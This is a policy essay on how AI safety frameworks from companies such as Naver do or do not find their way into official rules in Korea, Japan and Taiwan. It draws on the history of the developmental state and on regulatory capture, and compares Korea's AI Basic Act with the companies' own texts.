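# When leading national AI firms write the safety templates their regulators adopt: lessons from Korea, Japan and Taiwan

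## How Korea, Japan and Taiwan made industrial policy with their leading firms

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence rely on the companies that build it, because those companies employ most of the people who understand it. Suppose a domestic AI company publishes a safety framework that describes the risks it tests its models for, how it runs the tests and what it does with the results. Some months later, a ministry has to issue a guideline on the same risks for every developer in the country. It has a deadline and perhaps a handful of staff who could read a technical evaluation critically. The company's document is public, in the national language and already organized into sections. Officials can copy its structure, invite the people who wrote it onto the drafting committee, or start from scratch, which takes longest.

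Korea, Japan and Taiwan are good places to study whether the public gets better or worse protection when officials borrow rules from the companies they regulate, a question that predates the AI industry. For decades after the Second World War, their governments worked closely with firms on the economic policies that affected them, and scholars have argued about the results for more than forty years.

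A national champion is a leading domestic firm, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, that a government supports or relies on to reach national goals. A regulatory template is a document whose structure, definitions or tests a regulator adopts in a law, decree, guideline or certification scheme. Co-drafting means that officials and regulated firms write a rule or standard together, usually in a committee or a standards body. Templates and co-drafting often go together, but a regulator can copy a published document without speaking to its author, and a committee full of company engineers can produce a text that does not draw on any one firm's framework.

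### What counts as capture

The usual worry about both practices is regulatory capture. The idea goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". Industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. Stigler expected them to seek barriers against new rivals more often than cash, since an industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

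Under the definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to serve the industry instead, and the industry both intends this and acts to bring it about. This standard is stricter than Stigler's, which infers a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Stigler's test is too easy to pass because nearly every rule benefits somebody. A benefit to industry is not enough to meet the stricter definition, since it may come from coincidence, official error, or a sound rule that firms happen to like.

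Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be with none. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the remedy for it is to repair the existing regulation.

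An AI guideline's resemblance to a company's framework therefore proves little by itself. Anyone alleging capture has to show that the borrowed text serves the public worse than a feasible alternative, and that the company worked to bring this about. That standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. It is also hard to apply in countries where the government's declared aim was to make the industry grow.

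### The developmental state

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson named such governments "developmental states" in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). A developmental state puts industrial growth first, takes a view on which industries the country should have, and uses a capable bureaucracy to steer private firms towards that goal. Johnson contrasted it with another kind of capitalist state, the regulatory state, such as the United States, which sets the rules of competition but takes no view on which industries the country should have. His model was Japan, where firms stayed in private hands and competed with one another, unlike in a Soviet-style command economy. A few, including Sony and Honda, succeeded without strong ties to the government.

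The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was at the centre of Japan's industrial policy. Johnson called it the "pilot agency", a Japanese commentator's term for the ministry that makes industrial policy and has the most influence over the others. Until 1964 MITI controlled the allocation of foreign currency, and so decided who could import machines and raw materials. It also had a say over foreign technology licences, cheap loans and tax breaks. These powers backed its best-known tool, administrative guidance, in which officials advised or asked firms to act without ordering them to. Firms that followed the guidance found it easier to get capital and permits.

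One strand of MITI's work, which the ministry called industrial rationalisation, comes close to the use of templates. Johnson cites a Japanese writer, Nawa Taro, who says the state finds out which practices of individual enterprises yield the most for the least cost, and then gets the rest of the industry to adopt them. On this description, Japanese officials were making the best firms' practices the industry norm long before AI safety frameworks existed.

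Johnson described what a powerful ministry could do. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans asked why some powerful states promoted industry while others plundered it. He compared predatory Zaire with developmental Korea, and placed Brazil and India in between. He attributed the difference to embedded autonomy, in which officials have close ties to industry but enough independence to act against a firm's wishes. That independence comes from within the bureaucracy, through competitive recruitment, long careers, and loyalty to the service above any outside patron.

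Evans thought that officials needed both autonomy and ties to firms. Without ties, they do not know what firms can do or where a plan has gone wrong, and they have no partners to carry it out. Officials who have ties but no autonomy end up serving the companies they know, and cannot impose a measure that helps the industry but costs a particular firm money. In *Escaping the periphery*, Wade (2018) similarly argues that close relations give the state information and corporate support for the national project, while autonomy lets it set a strategy and discipline the owners of capital.

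Governments in the region usually disciplined firms by attaching performance conditions to their help, such as closing the price and quality gap with imports by a fixed date. The economist Alice Amsden called this exchange reciprocity. "Society" in this literature mostly means business. Wade acknowledges that labour unions had little voice in these close relations, especially in Korea and Taiwan before the late 1980s, and that governments tightly controlled non-governmental organisations.

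### Three ways of working with firms

All three countries had a pilot agency. *The Adaptive Developmental State in East Asia* (Wong, 2004) lists Korea's Economic Planning Board, Taiwan's Council for Economic Planning and Development, and Japan's MITI, and notes that each recruited from its country's top university. The agencies dealt with very different kinds of industry.

In Korea a handful of family-controlled conglomerates, the chaebol, dealt with a strong planning board and, above it, the president. Park Chung-hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, met their heads regularly to hear how exports were going. In the car industry, for example, an oil shock left all three domestic carmakers, Hyundai, Daewoo and Kia, facing bankruptcy in 1980. According to *Building on a swamp* (Cherif, Hasanov and Xie, 2026), the board concluded that the home market was too small for three, and in 1981 it forced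 Kia out of passenger cars. From 1982 it made carmakers report export targets, then rewarded or punished them based on the results. Exports rose from about 26,000 vehicles in 1981 to 576,000 in 1988. When Samsung tried to enter the industry with Chrysler in 1989, the board refused.

However, the board's power depended partly on the president. During the 1970s Park preferred to build up heavy industry behind tariffs, and he largely bypassed the board, which wanted carmakers to compete abroad. The board prevailed only after his death, when a new president shared its view. A Korean ministry could overrule a conglomerate if the president backed it.

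Japan had more large firms in each industry, and officials usually met them as a group. Trade associations gathered their members' views, and advisory councils such as the Industrial Structure Council, set up in 1964, brought company executives together with academics and bankers. Personal ties helped too, since senior officials retired between 50 and 55 and often moved to powerful posts in business. In 1962 and 1963 MITI tried to turn consultation into law, promoting a bill under which officials, firms and banks would jointly settle the future of designated industries. Bankers and many industrialists objected, the bill died in parliament, and the ministry went back to guidance. Amaya Naohiro, whom Johnson quotes, thought the bill's fatal flaw was that it made explicit what everyone had until then accepted as implicit.

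*Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) compares Japan's aircraft, petrochemical and mainframe computer industries, in which the government favoured limiting the number of firms and supporting them. The measures had very different effects, and some failed.

Taiwan had fewer very large firms, and in the 1960s and 1970s its private firms would not risk money on semiconductors. The state therefore did the technical work itself through the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a semi-public body that opened in 1973 and employed more than 4,000 electronics specialists by the 1980s. ITRI licensed foreign technology on behalf of Taiwanese firms, trained their engineers and gave away its research. Cherif and colleagues count 18 companies that ITRI and its electronics laboratory created in the 1980s. The chipmakers UMC and TSMC came out of that laboratory.

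Taiwan's government also had influence within business associations. Wade writes that any industry with more than five firms had to form an association, and that while the firms elected its officers, the government or the ruling party appointed its secretary. The government was short of specialists and sought advice from outside the firms it meant to guide. From 1979, a group of experts, nearly all of them foreigners, had what amounted to a veto over technology policy.

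Of the three governments, Taiwan's had the most technical expertise of its own. Even so, ITRI stopped creating new companies in the 1990s, and Cherif and colleagues attribute the decision to lobbying by the companies it had already created, which had since grown. Stigler would have expected something close to this from an established industry with political influence.

If AI guidelines followed the same pattern as policy for cars and chips, a Korean guideline would show the influence of one or two very large companies, a Japanese one would reflect what all of an industry's members could accept, and a Taiwanese one would be first drafted in a public institute. This is a guess from history, and only the AI documents can confirm it.

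### Growth was the goal, and safety was not

Research on developmental states is seriously limited as a guide to AI safety because researchers wanted to explain why three poor or ruined economies became rich, so they measured output, exports and income. Even on that subject the evidence has gaps. Wade, who gives the state much of the credit, concedes that there is no conclusive evidence on what its interventions achieved, because the causes are too hard to disentangle. On safety there is hardly any evidence. Cherif and colleagues mention that as late as the 1970s the Korean government trusted its manufacturers so little that it forbade them to make safety-related car parts. Evidently a developmental state could restrict, on safety grounds, the firms it was supporting, though the literature has not made much of this.

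The mechanism that kept favoured firms honest about growth also does not carry over to safety. Officials could judge a firm by its export sales, which it could not easily fake because foreign customers decided whether to buy. They could judge production methods too, since a cheaper process shows up in the accounts. Safety has no such outside check. A company that tests its models badly may go years without an accident, and a ministry that has adopted its procedures will see nothing wrong.

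Johnson wrote that a state organised around one national goal has more trouble than a regulatory state in noticing harms that lie outside the goal. He compared such a state to an army that judges its generals by whether they win. Japan continued to pursue rapid growth long after evidence of grave environmental damage was common knowledge.

The best-known case is Minamata, a coastal town in southern Japan. The chemical company Chisso ran a factory there that used a mercury catalyst to make acetaldehyde, an ingredient for plastics, and discharged the waste into the sea. In May 1956 doctors reported an unexplained disease of the nervous system. The victims turned out to be people who ate local fish and shellfish. Researchers at Kumamoto University pointed to organic mercury in July 1959. That November an advisory council to the Ministry of Health and Welfare reached the same conclusion, and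 the government promptly disbanded the group that had done the work.

MITI wanted the chemical industry to grow, and Chisso was one of its important producers. The ministry maintained that nobody had yet traced the mercury to the factory. The industry's trade association blamed explosives dumped in the bay at the end of the war for poisoning the fish. But in October 1959 the head of Chisso's hospital, Hosokawa Hajime, had watched a cat develop the disease after he fed it waste from the acetaldehyde plant, and the company kept the result secret. The government did not officially name Chisso's waste as the cause until September 1968, four months after the factory had stopped using the process that produced it. In 2004 Japan's Supreme Court held the state liable for the harm done from January 1960 onwards, ruling that officials by then had both the knowledge and the legal power to stop the discharge.

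Some of this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since Chisso deliberately hid evidence and the trade association deliberately obscured the rest. MITI's part is harder to classify as capture, because the ministry already wanted what the company wanted and needed little persuading. A ministry focused on growth can discount harm for years without being captured, and a search for improper influence would then find nothing. The advisory council's experts got the science right in 1959, but it made no difference because the ministries that could have acted on the finding chose not to.

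Johnson added that a developmental state can act faster than a regulatory one once it changes its goal, and he thought Japan's handling of pollution in the 1970s showed this. Parliament passed fourteen pollution laws in 1970 and a separate Environment Agency opened the following year, more than ten years too late for the people of Minamata.

### Do these states still work this way?

Many of the tools these governments used for industrial policy are gone. Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s, and world trade rules restricted subsidies and tariffs. Carroll and Jarvis, in *Disembedding Autonomy*, consider the picture of "Japan Inc." and its Korean and Taiwanese counterparts outdated. They cite Japan's financial reforms of 1996, the loosening of its cross-owned business groups, and the privatisation of Japan Post, whose savings deposits had long financed the government. But they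 say it is too early to declare the developmental state dead.

Other scholars put more weight on continuity. Wong, writing after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, describes the developmental state as adapting. Wade argues that it has evolved and disagrees with the political economist Iain Pirie, who declared it dead in 2017. Wade says the governments of Korea and Taiwan have largely stopped allocating credit, and most firms no longer need subsidies or protection, but officials still see it as their job to push the economy into new industries.

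*From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026) finds "classic features of the developmental state", including close coordination between state and industry, in the AI strategies of all three countries. Japan approved a $65 billion package in 2024 for data centres, supercomputers and chip manufacturing. Korea has a presidential AI council, a $22.6 billion support package and plans for a state-owned computing centre. Taiwan has set aside $3 billion over three years. Buzna also reports problems in carrying out these plans: fragmented institutions in Korea, budget delays and energy shortages in Taiwan, and a public administration in Japan that still works partly on paper.

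This short commentary relies mainly on strategies and budgets, which are better evidence of what governments want than of how officials deal with a reluctant company. Cherif and colleagues, also writing in 2026, recommend the old pilot agencies as a model for other countries, but nearly all their evidence on relations with firms dates from before 2000. Neither work describes a recent case in which one of these governments made a leading technology company act against its wishes.

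Of the two halves of Evans's formula, the close ties between officials and leading firms have probably survived better than the state's power to discipline those firms. Officials and firms still work closely together, and AI has probably brought them closer, but a company that can raise its own money abroad has less to fear from a ministry than Kia had in 1981. Governments could regain some of that leverage by offering public computing power and subsidised loans, provided that they attach conditions and are willing to withdraw the support.

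## How company safety documents enter official rules in Korea

Naver, which runs Korea's most used search engine, published an AI safety framework in June 2024. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act six months later, and in January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT issued guidelines on how developers can comply with it. The documents suggest that the law and guidelines drew mostly on other sources, although Naver's framework came early enough to have shaped the law.

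At least one researcher at a state institute expected company practice to end up in law. *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (정, 2024) compares what Korean and foreign experts think of safety practices for advanced AI. In a side note, 정 writes that companies try out different practices, the best ones emerge, governments put those into guidelines and standards, and a legislature finally turns them into law. 정 wrote this at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) as a personal view, which ETRI did not adopt. It is still of interest because ETRI houses Korea's AI Safety Institute, which later wrote the official guideline on the most powerful models.

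In Korea, an international pledge came before Naver's safety framework, and the legal duty came before the guideline. Naver attended the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, according to its blog (Naver, 2024). At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most capable models, and to publish a framework explaining how. The outline of the framework Naver published a few weeks later therefore followed a text that governments and foreign companies had already agreed on.

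### What Naver promised in 2024

Naver's framework was the first attempt of its kind in South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. It covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. Naver (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse includes using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

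When assessing the risk of loss of control, Naver sorts AI systems into three levels. It sets no evaluation schedule for "hyper-scale" systems, the lowest level, and puts off setting one for "future AI" until such systems exist. The middle level is "frontier AI", the most capable systems that exist now or will exist within a few years. Naver aims to evaluate these every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It does not define a sixfold increase in performance, but suggests that the amount of computing can indicate this, since larger systems usually perform better.

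Both numbers had already appeared in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, in which the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. Naver does not say where its figures came from, but the match is hard to explain unless Naver had read DeepMind's framework. A regulator who copied this part of Naver's framework would probably have been indirectly copying a foreign company's.

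Naver classifies misuse risk by whether a system has a general or special purpose and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. It releases general-purpose systems with a low need and then monitors them, but holds back those with a high need until it has added protections. It limits special-purpose systems with a low need to authorised users and commits to not deploying those with a high need.

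That last promise is the strictest in the framework, and it depends entirely on how Naver judges the need for guardrails. The test sets named in the framework, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, cover sensitive questions and social bias in Korean. They are useful for a Korean chatbot, but they would not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Naver's Future AI Center discusses possible risks, a working group decides which to take to the board, and the board makes the final decision. The framework gives no outside body a role in that process.

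Other large Korean firms also have safety documents. Kakao, which runs the country's dominant messaging app, announced an AI Safety Initiative in October 2024. LG's AI research arm reviews its projects against a set of ethics principles, and SK Telecom has governance principles it calls "T.H.E. AI". These are closer to corporate ethics programmes than Naver's 2024 text is. Naver's text sets a fixed evaluation interval and includes a scenario of human disempowerment, so anything specific that official rules took from it would be easier to recognise than material from the other firms.

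### The layers of the law and who wrote them

The law firm Baker Botts describes Korean AI law as a hierarchy of four layers: the Act, an enforcement decree, ministerial notices and guidelines. The safety duty for very large models involves all four. Article 32 of the Act creates the duty. The decree sets the training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs, counting all the calculations used to train the system. The notice specifies which measures developers must take and when they must report. The guideline, which is not legally binding, supplies methods, examples and forms, including three ways to work out how much computing a system has used.

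*인공지능기본법상 안전 개념에 대한 법적 연구* (김 and 홍, 2026) points out that the Act uses the word "safety" in many provisions without defining it, and argues that this leaves the scope of the safety duties unclear. Whoever drafts the notices and guidelines under the Act therefore decides much of what a developer has to do.

The most detailed account of who did the drafting comes from a law professor at Seoul National University. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes a task force of about 80 experts that the ministry set up in January 2025 to support the agencies writing the lower-level rules. The work was divided by subject:

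- The National Information Society Agency (NIA), which had also drafted the original bill, took the guideline on which systems count as high-impact.
- The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), Korea's standards body for the sector, took two guidelines, on the duties of high-impact AI operators and on transparency.
- The AI Safety Institute took the guideline on the safety of the largest models.
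- The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy research institute, took the guideline on impact assessments.

Park criticizes the Act and has a stake in the argument. He sits on the presidential AI council, which has since called for amendments, and in 2021 he advised the ministry against copying the EU. His research also has ministry funding. None of this gives him an obvious reason to hide a company's role, and he discusses industry lobbying openly.

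By Park's account, the ministry gave the first drafts to public and semi-public institutes, so the drafting resembled Taiwan's old pattern more than Korea's. But Park does not say who employed the 80 experts, so they may have included company staff. He says the earlier task forces, which worked on the bill between 2020 and 2023, were made up mainly of law-firm practitioners, scholars and other specialists.

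Companies had other ways to reach the drafters. TTA's members include telecoms operators and electronics manufacturers. The AI Safety Institute has a consortium of outside organisations and has published members' material under its own name at least once. *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026), Korea AISI's Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report, adds examples of legal and technical developments from consortium members. The addition is small, and developers don't have to comply with it.

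Staff also brought knowledge of company frameworks to the AI Safety Institute. The state-funded Software Policy and Research Institute surveyed leading companies' safety teams and frameworks in a report by 장, 노 and colleagues. *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper by 유, 노 and 조 on how to define AI safety, lists two of that report's four authors, Noh Jae-won and Cho Ji-yeon, at the AI Safety Institute. The AI Safety Institute, which wrote the safety guideline, thus employed people who had already studied company frameworks. Reading these frameworks is part of the job, and nothing suggests that either of them copied one.

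Finally, the ministry consulted industry on the draft notices and guidelines, according to the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee. The firm says the drafters emphasized promoting the industry more than regulating it, and drew on legal developments in the United States, the EU and Japan.

### Setting Article 32 beside Naver's framework

Unusual details that appear in both a company's safety document and an official rule are better evidence of borrowing than common phrases. These details might be a number, a category or a sequence of steps that a drafter would be unlikely to arrive at independently. A shared recommendation to assess risks doesn't show borrowing, because nearly everyone who writes about AI safety makes it.

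Article 32 requires a developer whose system reaches the computing threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. The developer must then submit the results to the minister, who publishes the detailed methods. The decree adds two conditions to the computing threshold. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be ones that could broadly and seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

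Park writes that the article follows the declarations governments signed at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and that it was partly inspired by SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The table adds Naver's framework to the comparison, along with Baker Botts' summary of the reporting timetable in the ministry's September 2025 draft notice.

| Element | Korean rules | Naver, 2024 | Probable origin |
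|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life | Article 32 | Yes, in nearly the same sequence | Seoul commitments, and common to US and EU texts |
| Monitor for accidents and respond to them | Article 32 | Monitoring after release, but no accident procedure | Similar duties in the EU AI Act and SB 1047 |
| Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs | Decree | Computing as an indicator, with no figure | Same figure in SB 1047 |
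| State-of-the-art technology | Decree | Similar definition of "frontier AI" | Cannot be traced |
| New report after a set time or a major change | Draft notice: every year, and within one month of a change | Every three months, or after a sixfold increase | Cannot be traced |
| Results go to the minister | Article 32 | No, the board decides | Ordinary regulatory practice |
| Loss of control as a named risk | Not in Article 32 | Yes | None needed |
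| Promise not to deploy the riskiest systems | Not in Article 32 | Yes | None needed |

The closest match, in the first row, is between Naver's system and Article 32. Naver said its system "identifies, evaluates, and manages" risks during development and deployment, and Article 32 uses almost the same verbs. Those verbs also appear in the Seoul commitments, which Naver had signed at a summit Korea hosted, so the company and the legislature most likely drew on the same international text.

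The computing threshold is clearer evidence of a foreign source. Naver suggested using computing power as an indicator but never gave a number, so a drafter working from its framework would have had to find one elsewhere. SB 1047 used the same figure as Korea, 10²⁶, whereas the EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk at 10²⁵, a tenth of that.

Naver's framework and the draft notice both use a three-month period, but this is a coincidence. Naver's framework sets three months as the interval between evaluations of a frontier model, while the draft notice gives a developer three months to file its first report, counted from confirmation that the system is covered. After that, the developer reports once a year, within a month of any material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. Both schedules combine a fixed interval with a trigger for major changes,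 but many other risk management systems do too, so the resemblance is too general to attribute to Naver.

Article 32 does not mention human disempowerment, a sixfold increase or a matrix that tells a developer when to withhold a system, which are the parts of the framework that would have identified Naver as the source. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines*, the final guideline covers the duty's applicability, the identification, evaluation and mitigation of foreseeable risks, and continuous monitoring. These headings follow the Act and would fit almost any company's framework.

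The evidence therefore does not show that officials copied Naver or any other Korean firm into Article 32 or the guideline that explains it. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister in charge of AI policy, told reporters that the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus" (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The textual comparison supports his account, at least on the safety duty.

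There is no documentary evidence that a ministry turned a domestic company's document into Article 32. But a company can influence a law without supplying its wording. Naver's framework, for example, may have helped persuade legislators that Korean firms could tolerate a safety duty. Comparing the texts would not reveal that kind of influence, or advice given in a meeting.

### The standards body's text

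The rules on high-impact AI, which cover systems used in areas such as hiring, lending, medical devices and transport, are a much clearer case of borrowing. Article 34 requires anyone who supplies such a system to have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, along with human oversight and documents that prove all this. TTA wrote a guideline with the Ministry of Science and ICT to explain these duties. The *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (guideline on the duties of high-impact AI operators) lists three main sources: TTA's own earlier guide to developing trustworthy AI, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the EU AI Act.

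The drafters provide tables that match each legal duty to passages in the three sources. For human oversight, for example, they cite two features from TTA's guide, a "safe mode" that takes effect when a system is attacked or its performance drops and a function that alerts the operator to problems. NIST recommends mechanisms to replace or deactivate a system that produces unintended results, and the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to stop the system. These passages support the guideline's advice on how humans should be able to intervene, and readers can use the tables to trace that advice to its sources.

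TTA was in a strong position because it wrote a voluntary guide and then used it as a source when writing the official guideline for a legal duty. This is a regulatory template in its plainest form, though its author was a standards body rather than a company.

The ministry gives three reasons for using TTA's guide. The guide is practical, with requirements for each stage of development. It builds on the government's earlier AI ethics standards, so some of its content began as official policy. The ministry also says that TTA understands Korean technology, industry and regulation better than anyone, so using its guide allows the ministry to set standards that Korean firms can realistically meet. The ministry considers such standards essential to getting firms to accept the guideline.

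The third reason deserves some caution, because a standards body that represents its members can mistake what they find convenient for what is feasible. Firms are more likely to follow a standard they find realistic, and a ministry with few specialists needs someone who knows what is technically possible. But the tables do not help distinguish feasibility from convenience, since they show which TTA passage supports a duty but not which engineer or company proposed that passage to TTA.

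Foreign texts limited how far TTA could follow its own preferences. Park finds that the risk management section corresponds reasonably well to NIST's framework, but the sections on explanation and user protection differ from it substantially. He attributes the difference mainly to the ministry's decision to protect "users", a group that includes companies buying an AI system, rather than the people the system affects. In hiring, for example, the user is the employer, while the job applicant is an affected person. The decision came from the Act's wording and the ministry's reading of it, and Park does not attribute it to TTA or any firm.

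The best-documented company text in the process came from an American lobby, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services. It sent comments on the bill in 2021 and on the draft rules in October 2025. Among other things, it asked the ministry not to make outside certification compulsory. The duties guideline advises larger operators to have their work checked by an independent unit inside the company or by an outside body. This is consistent with the alliance's request, but many Korean firms presumably wanted the same thing, so the request may not have caused the outcome.

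Officials are also open about taking future templates from Europe. Park reports that the impact assessment guideline says the ministry will revise it once the EU publishes its own template, so that the two are compatible. *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (Korea AISI, 2026) announces the AI Safety Institute's Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The guide is meant to make the code easier to understand and does not make European practice a duty in Korea, but it gives Korean officials a detailed worked example in their own language.

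### When other measures count as compliance

Companies might not need to shape an official rule if they could satisfy it with their own framework. On a first reading, Article 34(3) seems to allow this. In the English translation that Park reproduces, an operator counts as having complied if it has taken measures "equivalent" to those in Article 34, in the way the decree prescribes.

The Korean text is narrower than the translation, which leaves out the words "under other statutes". As the Ministry of Science and ICT quotes it, the clause covers equivalent measures that an operator has taken under other statutes. Its purpose is to prevent two laws from requiring the same work. According to Park, the list of what qualifies, attached to Article 27(5) of the decree, covers digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. Operators on the list are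 excused from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. A company that makes AI-based medical devices can therefore rely on what it did under medical law, but Naver cannot rely on its framework, because the framework is not a measure under any statute.

A neighbouring provision, Article 27(3) of the decree, gives private arrangements more weight. If a business receives a system from a developer and makes no major change to the system's function, whatever the developer has done to fulfil the first three duties (risk management, explanation and user protection) also counts for the business. Suppose a developer builds a high-impact hiring tool, fulfils all three duties and supplies the tool to a smaller firm, which sells it on to employers. The smaller firm does not have to draw up its own risk plan, but it does have to arrange human oversight and keep documents.

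The ministry judges whether a change is major by considering performance, safety, purpose, context and reliability together. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a new high-impact system has made a major change and takes on the developer's duties. This prevents firms from relying on the compliance of a model supplier that never considered their use. But where the provision applies, a large developer's procedures count as compliance for every firm that resells its product. If one supplier dominated a sector, its way of assessing risk would spread across that sector without any official copying it.

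A company with a mature safety framework can also use it as evidence of compliance. The ministry provides a standard form for proving compliance but tells operators that they may adapt it, or instead cite existing in-house documents and management systems if these already cover the required content. This is reasonable, since rewriting a good document to fit a government form doesn't make anyone safer. However, inspectors may receive each company's account in its own structure and vocabulary, which makes firms harder to compare.

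A company's framework can be its main evidence that it has complied with the Act, though it does not legally replace the Act. Whether officials can test that evidence depends on their knowledge and their powers, including fines, which the ministry is holding off on during a grace period of at least a year.

### How the law changed Naver's framework

In July 2026 Naver published a second version of its framework. This time there is direct evidence that Naver borrowed from the state.

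Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) lists three reasons for the revision: Naver was adding AI to its search, shopping and other services; those services increasingly combined several models, some from other companies; and the AI Basic Act had come into force. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, gave the same reasons at a forum in Seoul, according to 박's ZDNet Korea report, *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (2026).

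Under the new version, Naver assesses services instead of models. The document names three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Naver reviews each combination of a group and a value as a type of risk. It then asks whether a service belongs to a "special domain", how widely people will use it, and how strongly it could affect those groups and values. A special-domain service with a high impact needs an assessment before launch and continued evaluation afterwards.

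Naver took its definition of the special domain from the law. The domain covers areas in which companies use high-impact AI "as defined under the AI Basic Act". Naver also promises clear notices when generative AI produces content that is hard to distinguish from real content and could mislead users. This is very close to Article 31(3), which already legally requires operators to label such images, video and sound.

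In March 2026, two months after the Act came into force, Naver also set up an AI Safety Center under its chief responsibility officer. Service teams carry out the framework, the centre supports and checks them, and a board committee makes the final decisions. Naver says the centre is independent of the teams it advises, as the ministry's guideline recommends for risk management staff. The company lists the AI Safety Institute and TTA among the organisations it works with, and says it wants to develop safety standards with policymakers and other companies. Some of what Naver learns from version 2.0 could therefore end up in the next official text.

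Version 2.0 omits loss of control, the three-month evaluation cycle and the sixfold trigger, and these omissions are at least as important as what it includes. Naver's 2024 matrix barred staff from deploying a system in the highest-risk category. For that category, the 2026 matrix calls for an assessment before launch and further evaluations afterward, and it no longer contains a commitment never to release a system. Naver says that it still checks whether each service meets its safety standards and that it has reworked the misuse risks from 2024 as risks to services.

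The law may have encouraged the change. Park writes that no Korean model reaches the computing threshold, so Naver has no legal reason under Article 32 to keep a programme for frontier risks. The transparency and high-impact rules apply to products, which the new version covers. But Naver's business was also moving towards products, and a company that puts AI into shopping and search would have needed a framework for services anyway. The published documents don't show how much of the change each factor explains.

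Jie reports that most systems that leave a person in charge of the decision do not count as high-impact under the ministry's guideline, and that the government said in January 2026 that no domestic service yet did. If Naver interprets the definition it borrowed as the ministry does, the special domain in its framework, which carries the strictest procedure the company has written for itself, currently covers few services, if any.

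## The same step in Japan, Taiwan, the United States and the European Union

Companies in Korea mostly had to approach the drafters of the AI rules from outside. In Japan, companies sit on the panel that revises the text. Taiwan has no large model developer to put on such a panel. The clearest cases of company safety frameworks becoming law are in the United States and the European Union, where the leading developers had published their frameworks before most of the rules on powerful models were finished.

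### Japan: companies on the panel

Japan's main rules for companies that develop or use AI are the voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. Two ministries first issued them in April 2024: the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, the successor to MITI) and the communications ministry, whose full name is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) calls them a "living document" that the ministries keep updating. Each ministry has its own expert panel, and the consultancy PwC works for both secretariats under contract.

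The latest revision took about six months, according to the communications ministry's slides of March 2026. In October 2025 officials asked panel members which points needed updating. The ministry's panel met in December and February to review the changes, which a parent council, the AI Network Society Promotion Council, had to approve. The ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

The ministry's November 2025 list of panel members has 32 names. Eleven members work for companies, six at Japanese firms (Fujitsu, SoftBank, Rakuten, KDDI, NEC and NTT Data) and five at the Japanese units of foreign firms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Meta). Academics and researchers hold about half the seats. Only two members clearly represent users: Kimura Tamayo of the consumer federation Shufuren, and Kondo Noriko, who runs a group that helps older people use technology.

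The companies' share has grown a little since October 2024, when seven of the 23 listed members were company employees. SoftBank, Rakuten, Meta and Amazon Web Services have since joined. Fujitsu, NEC, NTT Data and IBM also have senior people on the parent council, so these four companies help revise the text and then approve it. The ministry does at least publish each member's employer, a detail missing from Park's account of Korea's 80-member task force.

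The Japanese communications ministry's minutes of a meeting on 16 February 2026, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 29 回） 議事概要* (2026), give some idea of how members influence the text. Officials said they had worked through more than 150 comments. The new version makes clear, for example, that fine-tuning a model counts as a developer's work. The member from the AI Governance Association, an industry body, welcomed this because many companies had been unsure which category they belonged to. KDDI's member asked for a note explaining that the treatment of AI agents was still under discussion, and the chair immediately agreed.

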